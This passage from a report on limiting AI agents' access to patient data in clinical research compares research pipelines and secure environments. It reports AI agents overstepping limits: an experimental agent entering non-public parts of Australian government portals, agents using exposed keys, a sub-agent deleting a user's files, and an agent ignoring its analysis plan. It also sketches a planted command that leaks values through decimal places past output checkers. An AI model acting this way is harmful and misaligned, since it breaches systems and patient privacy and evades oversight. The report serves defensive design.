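The tool list has two other weaknesses. The planning agent both searches PubMed, a database of medical papers, and queries patient records. It can therefore read text from strangers, read sensitive data and send search terms out, a combination that Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa's elastic scheme forbids. Splitting it into one agent that searches the literature and another that queries the records would fix this. Every agent can also change which company's model it uses, a setting that an administrator should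 control.

### RESCUE

RESCUE (Liu, Geltzeiler and colleagues, 2026) uses identifiable records at Boston Children's Hospital to find children who may have an undiagnosed genetic disease and could benefit from DNA sequencing. Its four agents run in a fixed order. The first sorts diagnosis and test codes into categories, the second trains a prediction model, the third applies the model to the hospital's patients, and the fourth reads the notes of those with the highest scores.

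The main restrictions are on the system's connections to the outside. The agents use OpenAI models through a private connection on Microsoft Azure. The hospital has turned off web browsing and tracing, a feature that records an agent's steps. Liu and colleagues state that no identifiable health information leaves the hospital's firewall. Because the data warehouse also runs on a cloud service, this boundary depends on contracts and network settings rather than the computers' physical location.

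Inside the boundary, each agent has a fixed set of skills, made up of written instructions, example queries and tested scripts. Liu and colleagues don't describe a separate database account or field permissions for each agent. The first agent, for example, queries the table that holds patients' clinical details, but it could probably sort the codes using only a list of them, their descriptions and the number of patients with each. Permission to read only a view with those three columns would let it work without reading any patient's row.

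The researchers added the example queries and scripts because early versions that relied on written instructions alone were hard to control and reproduce. A tested query requests the same columns each time, so the agents are less likely to read more data than they need by accident. But the agents run on a version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which can write new code, so only a database permission would reliably stop a broader query.

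RESCUE is more selective with clinical notes. The fourth agent first receives information about each patient's notes without their text, then samples up to ten notes, favouring those that mention genetics. Liu and colleagues did this to reduce calls to the model, but it also reduces what the agent reads. In their evaluation, the agent processed 2,729 patients, about 1.6 per cent of the 175,842 eligible for screening. It could still read the full text of the notes it sampled. The software also stores results locally after each patient, which creates another set of files to protect.

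A genetic counsellor reviewed 15 patients flagged by both RESCUE's model and an older set of rules, and judged 12 worth contacting about testing. The sample is small, but it shows why a hospital might accept broad access, since a search for overlooked patients has to include many who turn out not to need help.

### Data-to-paper

Data-to-paper is an older pipeline that limits what each step receives, although its developers did this mainly for accuracy. In *Autonomous LLM-Driven Research* (2024), Ifargan, Hafner and Kishony divided a study into 17 steps, from exploring the data to assembling the paper. Each step runs in a separate conversation with a language model, and an ordinary program inserts a fixed selection of earlier results. For example, the step that writes the discussion receives inputs including a description of the dataset and the draft title and abstract.

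The model writes Python code, the program runs it on the raw data files, and the model receives the output. Ifargan and colleagues wanted to prevent mistakes caused by irrelevant information and to trace every number in the paper to the code that produced it. The same design would keep most patient rows out of the model's context. However, the program limits only what it passes between steps. The code can still read every column in the file, and if it prints a row, that row may enter the conversation.

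Narrower tasks also made the system more accurate. When the researchers asked it to reproduce a published comparison of several prediction models, 90 per cent of its papers contained major errors. That share fell to between 10 and 20 per cent when they asked for fewer models. The system used language models from the ChatGPT 3.5 and 4 generations, so newer ones would probably do better on both tasks. The result supports a narrow analysis plan, but the researchers didn't test limiting the data fields the system could access.

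### An agent that departed from its plan

A study at University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital shows that an agent can have a detailed plan and still not follow it. The study, *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026), used public data on 7,802 eyes treated for macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. The researchers did 27 runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6, with different amounts of guidance and in three versions of the software, and compared its work with a published analysis of the same data.

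In nine of the runs, the agent received a written analysis plan for a Cox model, a type of regression for the time until an event. The plan included an instruction to leave the number of injections out of the formula, and the reason for it. In all eight runs that finished, the formula included the number of injections.

In the published analysis, every five extra letters that a patient could read on an eye chart at the start raised the rate of reaching good vision by 43 per cent. The error lowered the agent's estimate to between 22 and 26 per cent in four of the eight runs. In the other four, the estimate stayed close to 43 per cent, so a reviewer who compared only the final estimates would have missed the wrong formula.

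The agent could not have made this mistake if its table had no injection column. A note to the study's results describes the injection count as a required variable that changes over time, so an earlier step may have needed it to arrange the data. If the pipeline were divided between agents, the one that builds the groups could use the count to arrange the data and then leave it out of the analysis agent's table. The researchers did not try this, since every run had access to the full public dataset.

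A field limit would not have prevented some of the other errors. In nine runs, the agent received only definitions of the outcomes and wrote its own plan. All six runs in two versions of the software selected 5,794 eyes for the first outcome instead of 5,978, because the code left out patients exactly at a cut-off. In a third version, one agent's plan excluded the injection count, but its code included it. An agent's code may not follow its own plan, so somebody has to compare the formula and selection rules with the approved version.

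The study tested one model on one clean dataset, so these error rates may not apply elsewhere. But it is good evidence that writing an exclusion into a plan, even with a reason, doesn't enforce it.

### OpenSAFELY

OpenSAFELY lets researchers analyse English general-practice records without seeing them. The Bennett Institute (2025), the Oxford group that develops it, explains that researchers write their code using dummy data, which are randomly generated records. Part of the code, in a language called ehrQL, defines the patients and variables the study needs. The rest runs the statistics in R, Python or Stata.

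Once the code works on the dummy data, the researcher submits it to run on the real records. According to OpenSAFELY, the software packs the code into a container and sends it to the secure environment that holds the records. Researchers can then see tables, graphs and log files through Airlock, a tool inside the secure environment. Before any result leaves, at least two trained people check that it doesn't reveal information about an individual. According to OpenSAFELY's documentation, checkers also make sure the results are consistent with the project's approval. Permanent public logs record who ran which code and what left the environment.

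OpenSAFELY does not give researchers extracts with codes in place of names, even inside the secure environment, because such records can often still identify people. Output checkers don't see the raw records either. The Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025) reports that most output-checking requests took less than seven days and most checks took less than 30 minutes.

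An AI agent could write the code instead of the researcher. It would need only the dummy data and the table descriptions, so no patient's row would enter its context, and it could use any company's model. A command planted in a real record would not reach the agent through the analysis, because the program that reads the record does not follow instructions in the text. The ehrQL code would also list the fields used, so anyone could compare them with the approved study.

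The main difficulty is fixing errors. Dummy data may not contain a kidney result written as "<15", so the code might fail only on the real records. The log could contain the cause of the failure, but an error message might also include a patient's value. A hospital could have an ordinary program return only the type of error and the line of code where it occurred.

Output checking also limits how fast an agent can work. If an agent outside the secure environment requested 1,000 intermediate results and two checkers each spent 30 minutes on every request, the checks would take 1,000 hours of staff time. A fixed plan avoids this because the agent requests only a few final tables. The Bennett Institute says the restriction also benefits science, because it discourages researchers from changing the analysis after seeing results.

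### The Five Safes and UK Biobank

Most secure research environments let approved researchers open records, try different analyses and look for errors, but only inside a closed computing system. Many services organise their controls around the Five Safes, a framework that covers the data, the projects, the people, the computing environment and the outputs. It grew out of a model that the UK's Office for National Statistics published in 2003.

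UK Biobank holds health data on half a million volunteers. BMJ Group's *Protecting health data at UK Biobank* reports that more than 22,000 researchers in 60 countries have used the data, in over 18,000 papers. UK Biobank (2026) reports that in 2012 researchers downloaded a specific dataset to answer a question stated in advance, and that from about 2016, as genetic data became available, they could also obtain broad datasets for exploration.

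UK Biobank opened an online analysis platform in 2021 and made it the default in 2024. It marked the files it supplied as non-downloadable, but researchers could still download their results. No software checked whether a results file contained participants' records.

In April 2026, UK Biobank learned that sellers were offering participants' data in three listings on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. In two cases, people who were not registered on the projects had used registered researchers' accounts. UK Biobank believes that in all three cases, the people responsible modified the data and exported them from its platform, which blocked downloads of the original files but not of new files made from them. The data contained no names or other direct identifiers, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought them.

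UK Biobank closed its Research Analysis Platform on 22 April, according to its *Ongoing closure of the UKB-RAP*. By December, the platform was reopening in stages, according to the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting*. UK Biobank planned to check outputs by hand at first, then introduce an automated system in early 2027. It estimated that manual checking at its scale would need more than 80 full-time staff.

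Closing the platform did not recover the older downloads. Of the roughly 1,500 institutions allowed to download data before the 2024 change, about 700 had not confirmed that they had deleted it. Some researchers had also accidentally published records when uploading their analysis code to GitHub. A coding agent could make the same mistake by publishing its whole project folder, which is another reason to keep patient files out of that folder.

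| System | What can read patients' rows | What enforces the restriction | What may leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARIS | Statistical tools, and probably the language model | A tool server that keeps users out of the databases | Outputs for users, and text sent to the model's provider |
| RESCUE | Agents that query the data warehouse | A private model connection, with web browsing off | No identifiable data, according to its developers |
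| Data-to-paper | Analysis code, and the model if the code prints rows | A program that selects the input for each step | The paper, and text sent to the model's provider |
| OpenSAFELY | The researcher's code, but not the researcher | Remote execution inside the secure environment | Results that two people have checked |
| UK Biobank before April 2026 | Registered researchers | Accounts, contracts and a block on downloading supplied files | Files presented as results, without a check |

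The developers of the three agent pipelines don't report which data fields each agent may access. OpenSAFELY comes closest to least privilege for whoever writes the code, although its designers built it for people rather than AI agents.

### The case for wide access in a closed environment

Supporters of closed environments can argue that field limits address the wrong problem. Patients suffer harm when their information leaks or someone uses it against them, and neither happens when a program loads an unused column in a sealed system and later deletes it. If the system is secure and somebody checks every output, the hospital can put its effort into those protections instead of maintaining a list of fields for each step.

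Wide access also helps researchers find what they didn't expect. In CARIS's three tests, the best prediction models used 10 to 55 variables. The software selected most of these by comparing many candidates, so nobody could have written the full lists in advance. An analyst who can see the records may also notice that one laboratory changed its units, which they might miss if given only seven finished columns.

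UK Biobank's 18,000 papers show that broad access can support research on a large scale, although many of them relied on downloaded data rather than a closed system. In 14 years, UK Biobank has learned of no participant being re-identified without their cooperation, but successful re-identification could easily go unreported. Some privacy campaigners also favour secure environments. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) argues that these environments let researchers do ambitious work without breaking promises to patients.

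These arguments are good when the researchers are human, and several also apply to agents. A closed network limits the damage from an agent's mistake, no matter which fields the agent can read. But there are several reasons the argument is weaker for agents, starting with the model itself.

### Language models inside secure environments

A research environment is no longer closed if its agents send their context to an outside model. In a 2026 guest post for DARE UK, a programme on secure research environments, researchers at University College London explain that isolation from the internet often prevents the use of cloud-based AI. They tested models that can run on ordinary computers, using survey data from which experienced researchers had created 102 variables. The best models completed up to 87.9 per cent of the data-preparation tasks. Smaller models more often wrote code that ran normally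 but gave wrong results. Running a model inside the environment is therefore practical for some work, but it may mean using a weaker model and checking its results more.

The UK Longitudinal Linkage Collaboration (UK LLC) links data from long-running health studies. Its policy, last changed in May 2026, forbids researchers to bring pre-trained AI models into its environment or take any model out. Researchers may still use AI methods there, but they can't install a ready-made language model to run an agent.

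Other rules concern models trained on patient data, because a model can memorise records and later reproduce them. UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* doesn't permit researchers to share a model that could generate participant-level data, which it treats as equivalent to sharing the records. *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes tiers of checks based on how likely an attack is and how sensitive the leaked data would be. These rules cover data that leaves the environment in a model, but not how much an agent may read while working inside it. The EHDS's technical requirements on permitted tools are not due until 2027.

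### How agents change the risks

An agent can query millions of values in minutes, far more than a person could read in a day, and produce a new table after each attempt. UK Biobank's estimate of 80 staff to check outputs was for human researchers, and agents could multiply the number of files. Automatic checking would help with the volume, but UK Biobank plans to use AI for part of it. If that AI reads text written by an agent, a planted command could pass from the agent to the checker.

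Closed networks also give only partial protection against instructions hidden in data. If a referral letter contains a command to leak patients' HbA1c values, the agent can't email them, but it could write them into the last decimal places of an ordinary table of averages. A checker looking for small groups might not notice. Rounding every figure to one decimal place would remove the hidden values, and withholding the letters would remove the command itself. The command could also make the agent change the analysis, which a privacy check on outputs is not meant to detect.

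The checks on people don't transfer well to agents. A service can train a researcher, require a signature and ban someone who breaks the rules. An agent that works under the researcher's account has passed none of these checks, and its actions are logged as the researcher's. The UK Biobank case shows that vetting a person helps little when somebody else uses that person's account. Even in a closed environment, each agent needs its own account and a named researcher who is responsible for it.

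A closed environment also doesn't keep the analysis within its plan. The Moorfields agent would have added the injection count just as easily on an isolated computer. For a study like the kidney study, the hospital can use both controls by putting the seven-column view inside the closed environment. If the agent can write its code from dummy data, the hospital can withhold all patient rows from it.

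Exploratory research needs a compromise. The researchers could let an agent explore 30 fields for a random tenth of the 4,000 patients, with the model running inside the environment and free text excluded. They would then write an analysis plan and test it on seven fields for the other 3,600. The agents would read 37,200 values (400 × 30 + 3,600 × 7) instead of the 120,000 needed to explore all 30 fields for everyone. The researchers could also use the second group to check whether a pattern found in the first was real, although 400 patients may be too few to reveal a rare side effect.

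## Incidents and surveys involving deployed agents

Incidents reveal failures that researchers did not set up. In 2024 an AI note-taker recorded doctors discussing patients at an Ontario hospital. In June 2026 an AI agent looking for Australian medicine statistics entered non-public parts of a government server, and in July another agent deleted most of a user's files. None of these agents was doing the statistical analysis for a clinical study, but each could reach more than its job required.

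### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model for internal use that did not have all the safeguards in its public products. One of the model's tasks was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. OpenAI intended the model to answer such questions from published statistics. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of the company's later statement.

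The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a national statistics agency, and failed. At around 4 or 5 am on 19 June, Canberra time, it moved on to Services Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website that produces tables about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent found a way into non-public parts of the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November.

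OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of earlier activity. The company had begun the review after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. It notified Services Australia by email on 10 September. According to the notice, the model had read parts of the portal's program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file on the server, all without needing a private account or password. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records, personal information or credentials.

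### Changes in the official account

OpenAI published a fuller account on 28 September. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologised and acknowledged that its models used Australian government websites in unauthorised ways. The statement reproduced by Gibson lists credentials among the items the model retrieved from Services Australia, which contradicts the notice of 10 September. This matters because whoever holds a credential may be able to use it elsewhere until it expires or is replaced.

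OpenAI still reported that the model had not accessed individual patient or client records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also said there was no evidence of access to personal information. According to Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, Albanese described the portal's contents as non-sensitive. But Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, describe a portal containing private information. If Albanese was right, the records were safe because the government kept them elsewhere, and we cannot tell from this case whether the agent would have left them alone.

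Outsiders have had little to check these accounts against, because neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs by 25 September, according to Martin (2026) in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*. Martin examined archived copies of the website, which suggested that it sent visitors to an entrance that needed no login, so the agent may not have had to bypass one. This weakens the early description of a break-in, although an entrance left open by design can still give visitors more access than its owner intended. It also doesn't fully explain OpenAI's later statement that the model ran commands on the server and retrieved internal files.

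### The agent's permissions and the portal's security

The agent got into the portal because of failures at both OpenAI, which controlled what the agent could connect to, and Services Australia, which controlled what visitors could do on the portal.

On OpenAI's side, the agent had a live internet connection. Smalley and Greig report that the company has since blocked live access in these research environments and now supplies stored copies of web pages. If that restriction had been in place in June, the agent could have read any published tables among the stored pages but could not have sent a request to the portal. A list of approved websites would probably have been less effective, because the portal was an obvious source for a question about medicine spending and a sensible list might well have included it.

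On the government's side, the server did things for an anonymous visitor that only its administrators should have been able to do. The agent had no permission to read the internal files, but the server had permission and used it on the agent's behalf. This makes the server a confused deputy, like the compiler that overwrote Tymshare's billing records.

| Control | Who could have applied it | Probable effect on the incident |
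|---|---|---|
| Stored web pages instead of live internet | OpenAI | The agent could not have contacted the portal |
| A list of approved websites | OpenAI | Little, if the list included the portal |
| A server that only produces public tables | Services Australia | The agent would have received public statistics |
| No credentials or unneeded files on the public server | Services Australia | The agent could have entered but found less |
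| A limit on the fields granted to the agent | Neither | None, because nobody had granted the agent this access |

The Medicare incident does not test field limits like those in the kidney study, because the Medicare agent had no account (last row). A seven-column view restricts what a database returns to an agent with an account.

It does suggest how a field limit could fail. A view hides the other 193 columns only while the database software works correctly. If the analysis agent found a flaw in that software, it might reach the hidden columns, which are still on the same server. A hospital can reduce this risk by copying the seven columns to a separate database and keeping the full extract on a machine that the agent's container cannot contact. The extra copy takes more work to maintain, but a flaw in the smaller database would expose only the study table.

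The planning and writing agents do not read patient rows, but both can search the literature. If they search over an open internet connection, either could behave as the Medicare agent did. A search service that returns text from an index would let them find papers without contacting publishers' websites directly.

### Three other government websites

OpenAI's review found activity on three more Australian sites. The company's descriptions, reproduced by Gibson, show how much the outcome depended on the site.

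At the Victorian Department of Health, agents found an exposed access key and used it to query a reporting system. They retrieved configuration details and aggregate survey statistics, but no identifiable survey responses. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this the department meant to be accessible. An exposed key's permissions limit the harm it can do, so a key that can return only totals is much safer to lose than one that can return each person's answers.

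In New South Wales, a model used a public crime-mapping tool that supplies credentials to every visitor's browser. The system returned operational logs and configuration details as well as website information, but no individual crime records. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, access controls held when the same company's agents tried to get around them, and the material the agents downloaded appears to have been public.

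The behaviour also occurred outside Australia. Martin reports an analysis by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, which found that agents used recognised attack techniques on several websites in May and June 2026, including that of a university library in New Mexico. Transluce linked the agents to groups that others had attributed to OpenAI, and said they were doing routine data retrieval at the time. OpenAI replied that much of this activity overlapped with cases it was already investigating.

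*OpenAI's Medicare Incident Raises Health Security Questions* (Robinson, 2026) quotes Albanese as saying that the Medicare agent "didn't accept no for an answer". The experiments on tool choice found a milder form of this problem: agents switched to more powerful tools after an error. A hospital should therefore expect an analysis agent to try another way when a query is refused, and should treat a series of refusals as a reason to stop the run. One request for a missing column may be a typing mistake, but twenty requests for postcodes under different names probably aren't.

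### Twelve weeks before anyone told the agency

OpenAI took almost eight weeks to record the incident and another 29 days to report it. Its email reached Services Australia at 2.42 am on 10 September, at an address meant for tips from the public. The agency's security staff saw it about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about it nine days after the email, according to Information Age.

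OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee on 6 October that staff had treated the matter as technical and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. He agreed that they should have gone directly to government officials (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). OpenAI's own assessment is that its current monitoring, introduced after the event, would have detected the activity and called staff for an urgent review.

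The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which examined the government's response, found that procedures designed for malicious attacks did not suit an incident of this kind. Staff were unsure whether the incident was new, so they did not consider its wider consequences early on. The review recommends that the government consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. It also advises agencies to reduce old technology and connect fewer systems to the internet. The government backed all 18 recommendations in November, according to *Australia Moves to Tighten AI Oversight After OpenAI Security Incident* (Ofonagoro, 2026).

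A hospital could have the same difficulty deciding which team should handle an agent's behaviour. If the analysis agent reads 4,000 addresses, the database team may see an incorrect permission, while the privacy office sees a possible breach. Under the GDPR, an organisation normally has 72 hours to notify the regulator after it becomes aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A hospital that left the first report in a general inbox over a weekend could use up most of that time.

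A hospital's search is also much easier than OpenAI's. OpenAI reviewed billions of training and evaluation runs, whose tasks covered many subjects and had no short lists of permitted data. In the kidney study, a program could check the database log against the seven approved fields after every run and report any difference the same day.

### A deleted home directory

In July 2026 a sub-agent of OpenAI's Codex deleted most of a user's home directory, the folder that holds a person's own files. The sub-agent had full access to the user's files, although coding work normally requires changes to only one project's folder. The case did not involve patient data, but it is a clear example of harm from inherited access.

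Whatever caused the deletion, limiting the sub-agent's write access to a project folder would have protected the rest of the user's files, though a faulty command could still have destroyed that project. An instruction to stay inside the folder would have been less dependable. The operating system applies a folder permission to every command, but in the MasDrift experiments, restrictions often disappeared when the lead agent restated a task for another agent.

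The kidney study has a similar risk when a step finishes and its temporary files need deleting. An agent with write access to the whole research folder could delete the extract by getting one folder name wrong, so a program outside the agent's container should delete the temporary files instead. The extract should be read-only for every agent, with a backup that none of them can change.

One user's loss shows that full access can make a mistake serious, but it does not show how often Codex sub-agents make such mistakes. Many people give coding agents broad access without losing anything, and few of them would report an uneventful session.

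### A note-taker at a hospital meeting

In September 2024, an AI note-taker belonging to a doctor who had left an Ontario hospital joined an online meeting and recorded a discussion of seven patients. The doctor's personal email address was still on the invitation list, and the software joined without the doctor. It then emailed its notes to the people on the list, including others who had left the hospital. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario reviewed the hospital's response.

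The note-taker got its access from the doctor's invitation, much as a sub-agent gets access from its parent's account. Nobody at the hospital had decided that this software should receive patient information. The hospital had never withdrawn an old permission, and the doctor's new software could use it.

A limit on database fields could not have prevented this, because people in a meeting say names and diagnoses aloud. The hospital needed to remove the doctor from the invitation list and check which people and software were joining. Short-lived credentials address the same weakness in a research pipeline. A recurring invitation can remain valid for years, but a 30-minute credential expires even if the hospital forgets to close an analysis agent's account after the kidney study.

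The two kinds of agent also fail in different ways. The note-taker exposed patients by sending its notes to people, who could see what had happened and report it. If an analysis agent reads a patient's address but leaves it out of its final table, nobody has a similar reason to complain.

### Incidents that nobody notices

None of these cases involves an analysis sub-agent leaking patient records, but that is weak evidence that no such leak has happened. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, includes the Medicare case, but collections like this can only include failures that somebody has discovered and described. If an agent reads more records than it needs and its answer shows no trace of this, the excess reading could easily go unreported.

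Reported incidents also can't provide a failure rate. Calculating one requires the number of comparable runs and the number of failures among them, reported or not. OpenAI has described the number of runs only as billions, and in September it expected its review of the failures to take months. Even a complete count would cover experimental models with reduced safeguards, so the rate for an analysis agent in a closed research environment could be much lower or higher.

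### Measurements of excess permissions

Researchers can measure excess permissions before an accident happens by comparing what software is allowed to do with what it needs or uses. The largest such measurements concern ordinary software rather than AI agents.

In 2022 Igibek Koishybayev and colleagues examined about 447,000 workflows on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. A workflow is an automated job, such as testing a program whenever somebody changes it. They found that 99.8 per cent of the workflows could change a project's contents when permission to read those contents would have been enough.

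The figure is so high mostly because GitHub normally gave each workflow write permission by default at the time, and few developers reduced it. GitHub made read-only access the default for new projects in 2023, so the percentage describes the site before that change. It also counts every workflow with excess access equally, whether a mistake would damage a trivial test project or a program used by thousands of people.

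Microsoft reported in 2023 that accounts in cloud computing systems, including those belonging to software, used only 1 per cent of the permissions they held. Microsoft sold software for managing permissions, so it had a commercial interest in the result. An unused permission may also be necessary, since an administrator might restore a database from a backup only once in five years but need to be able to do so at any time.

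The kidney study has less of this uncertainty, because its analysis plan names the necessary fields before the agent uses any of them.

Both measurements support the view that organisations grant far more access than necessary when nobody has to justify it, but they cannot show how much harm would be prevented by granting less. Researchers would have to reduce the permissions of some systems, leave similar ones unchanged, and compare the two groups' accidents and failed jobs.

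### Asking health leaders

Surveys cover more organisations than incident reports do, but they record what people know or believe. Imprivata, which sells access-control products, surveyed 250 US health leaders in 2026. Even if it had chosen them at random, a result near 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. The company also benefits if hospitals conclude that their access controls are inadequate, so its question wording and choice of respondents deserve close scrutiny.

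The respondents' positions are a further limitation. A hospital executive can say whether the hospital has a policy on AI agents, but probably can't say which columns an agent read on a given day. Database administrators could find this in their logs. A more informative survey would ask them which fields each agent may read, which it has read in the past month, and which are in its approved plan.
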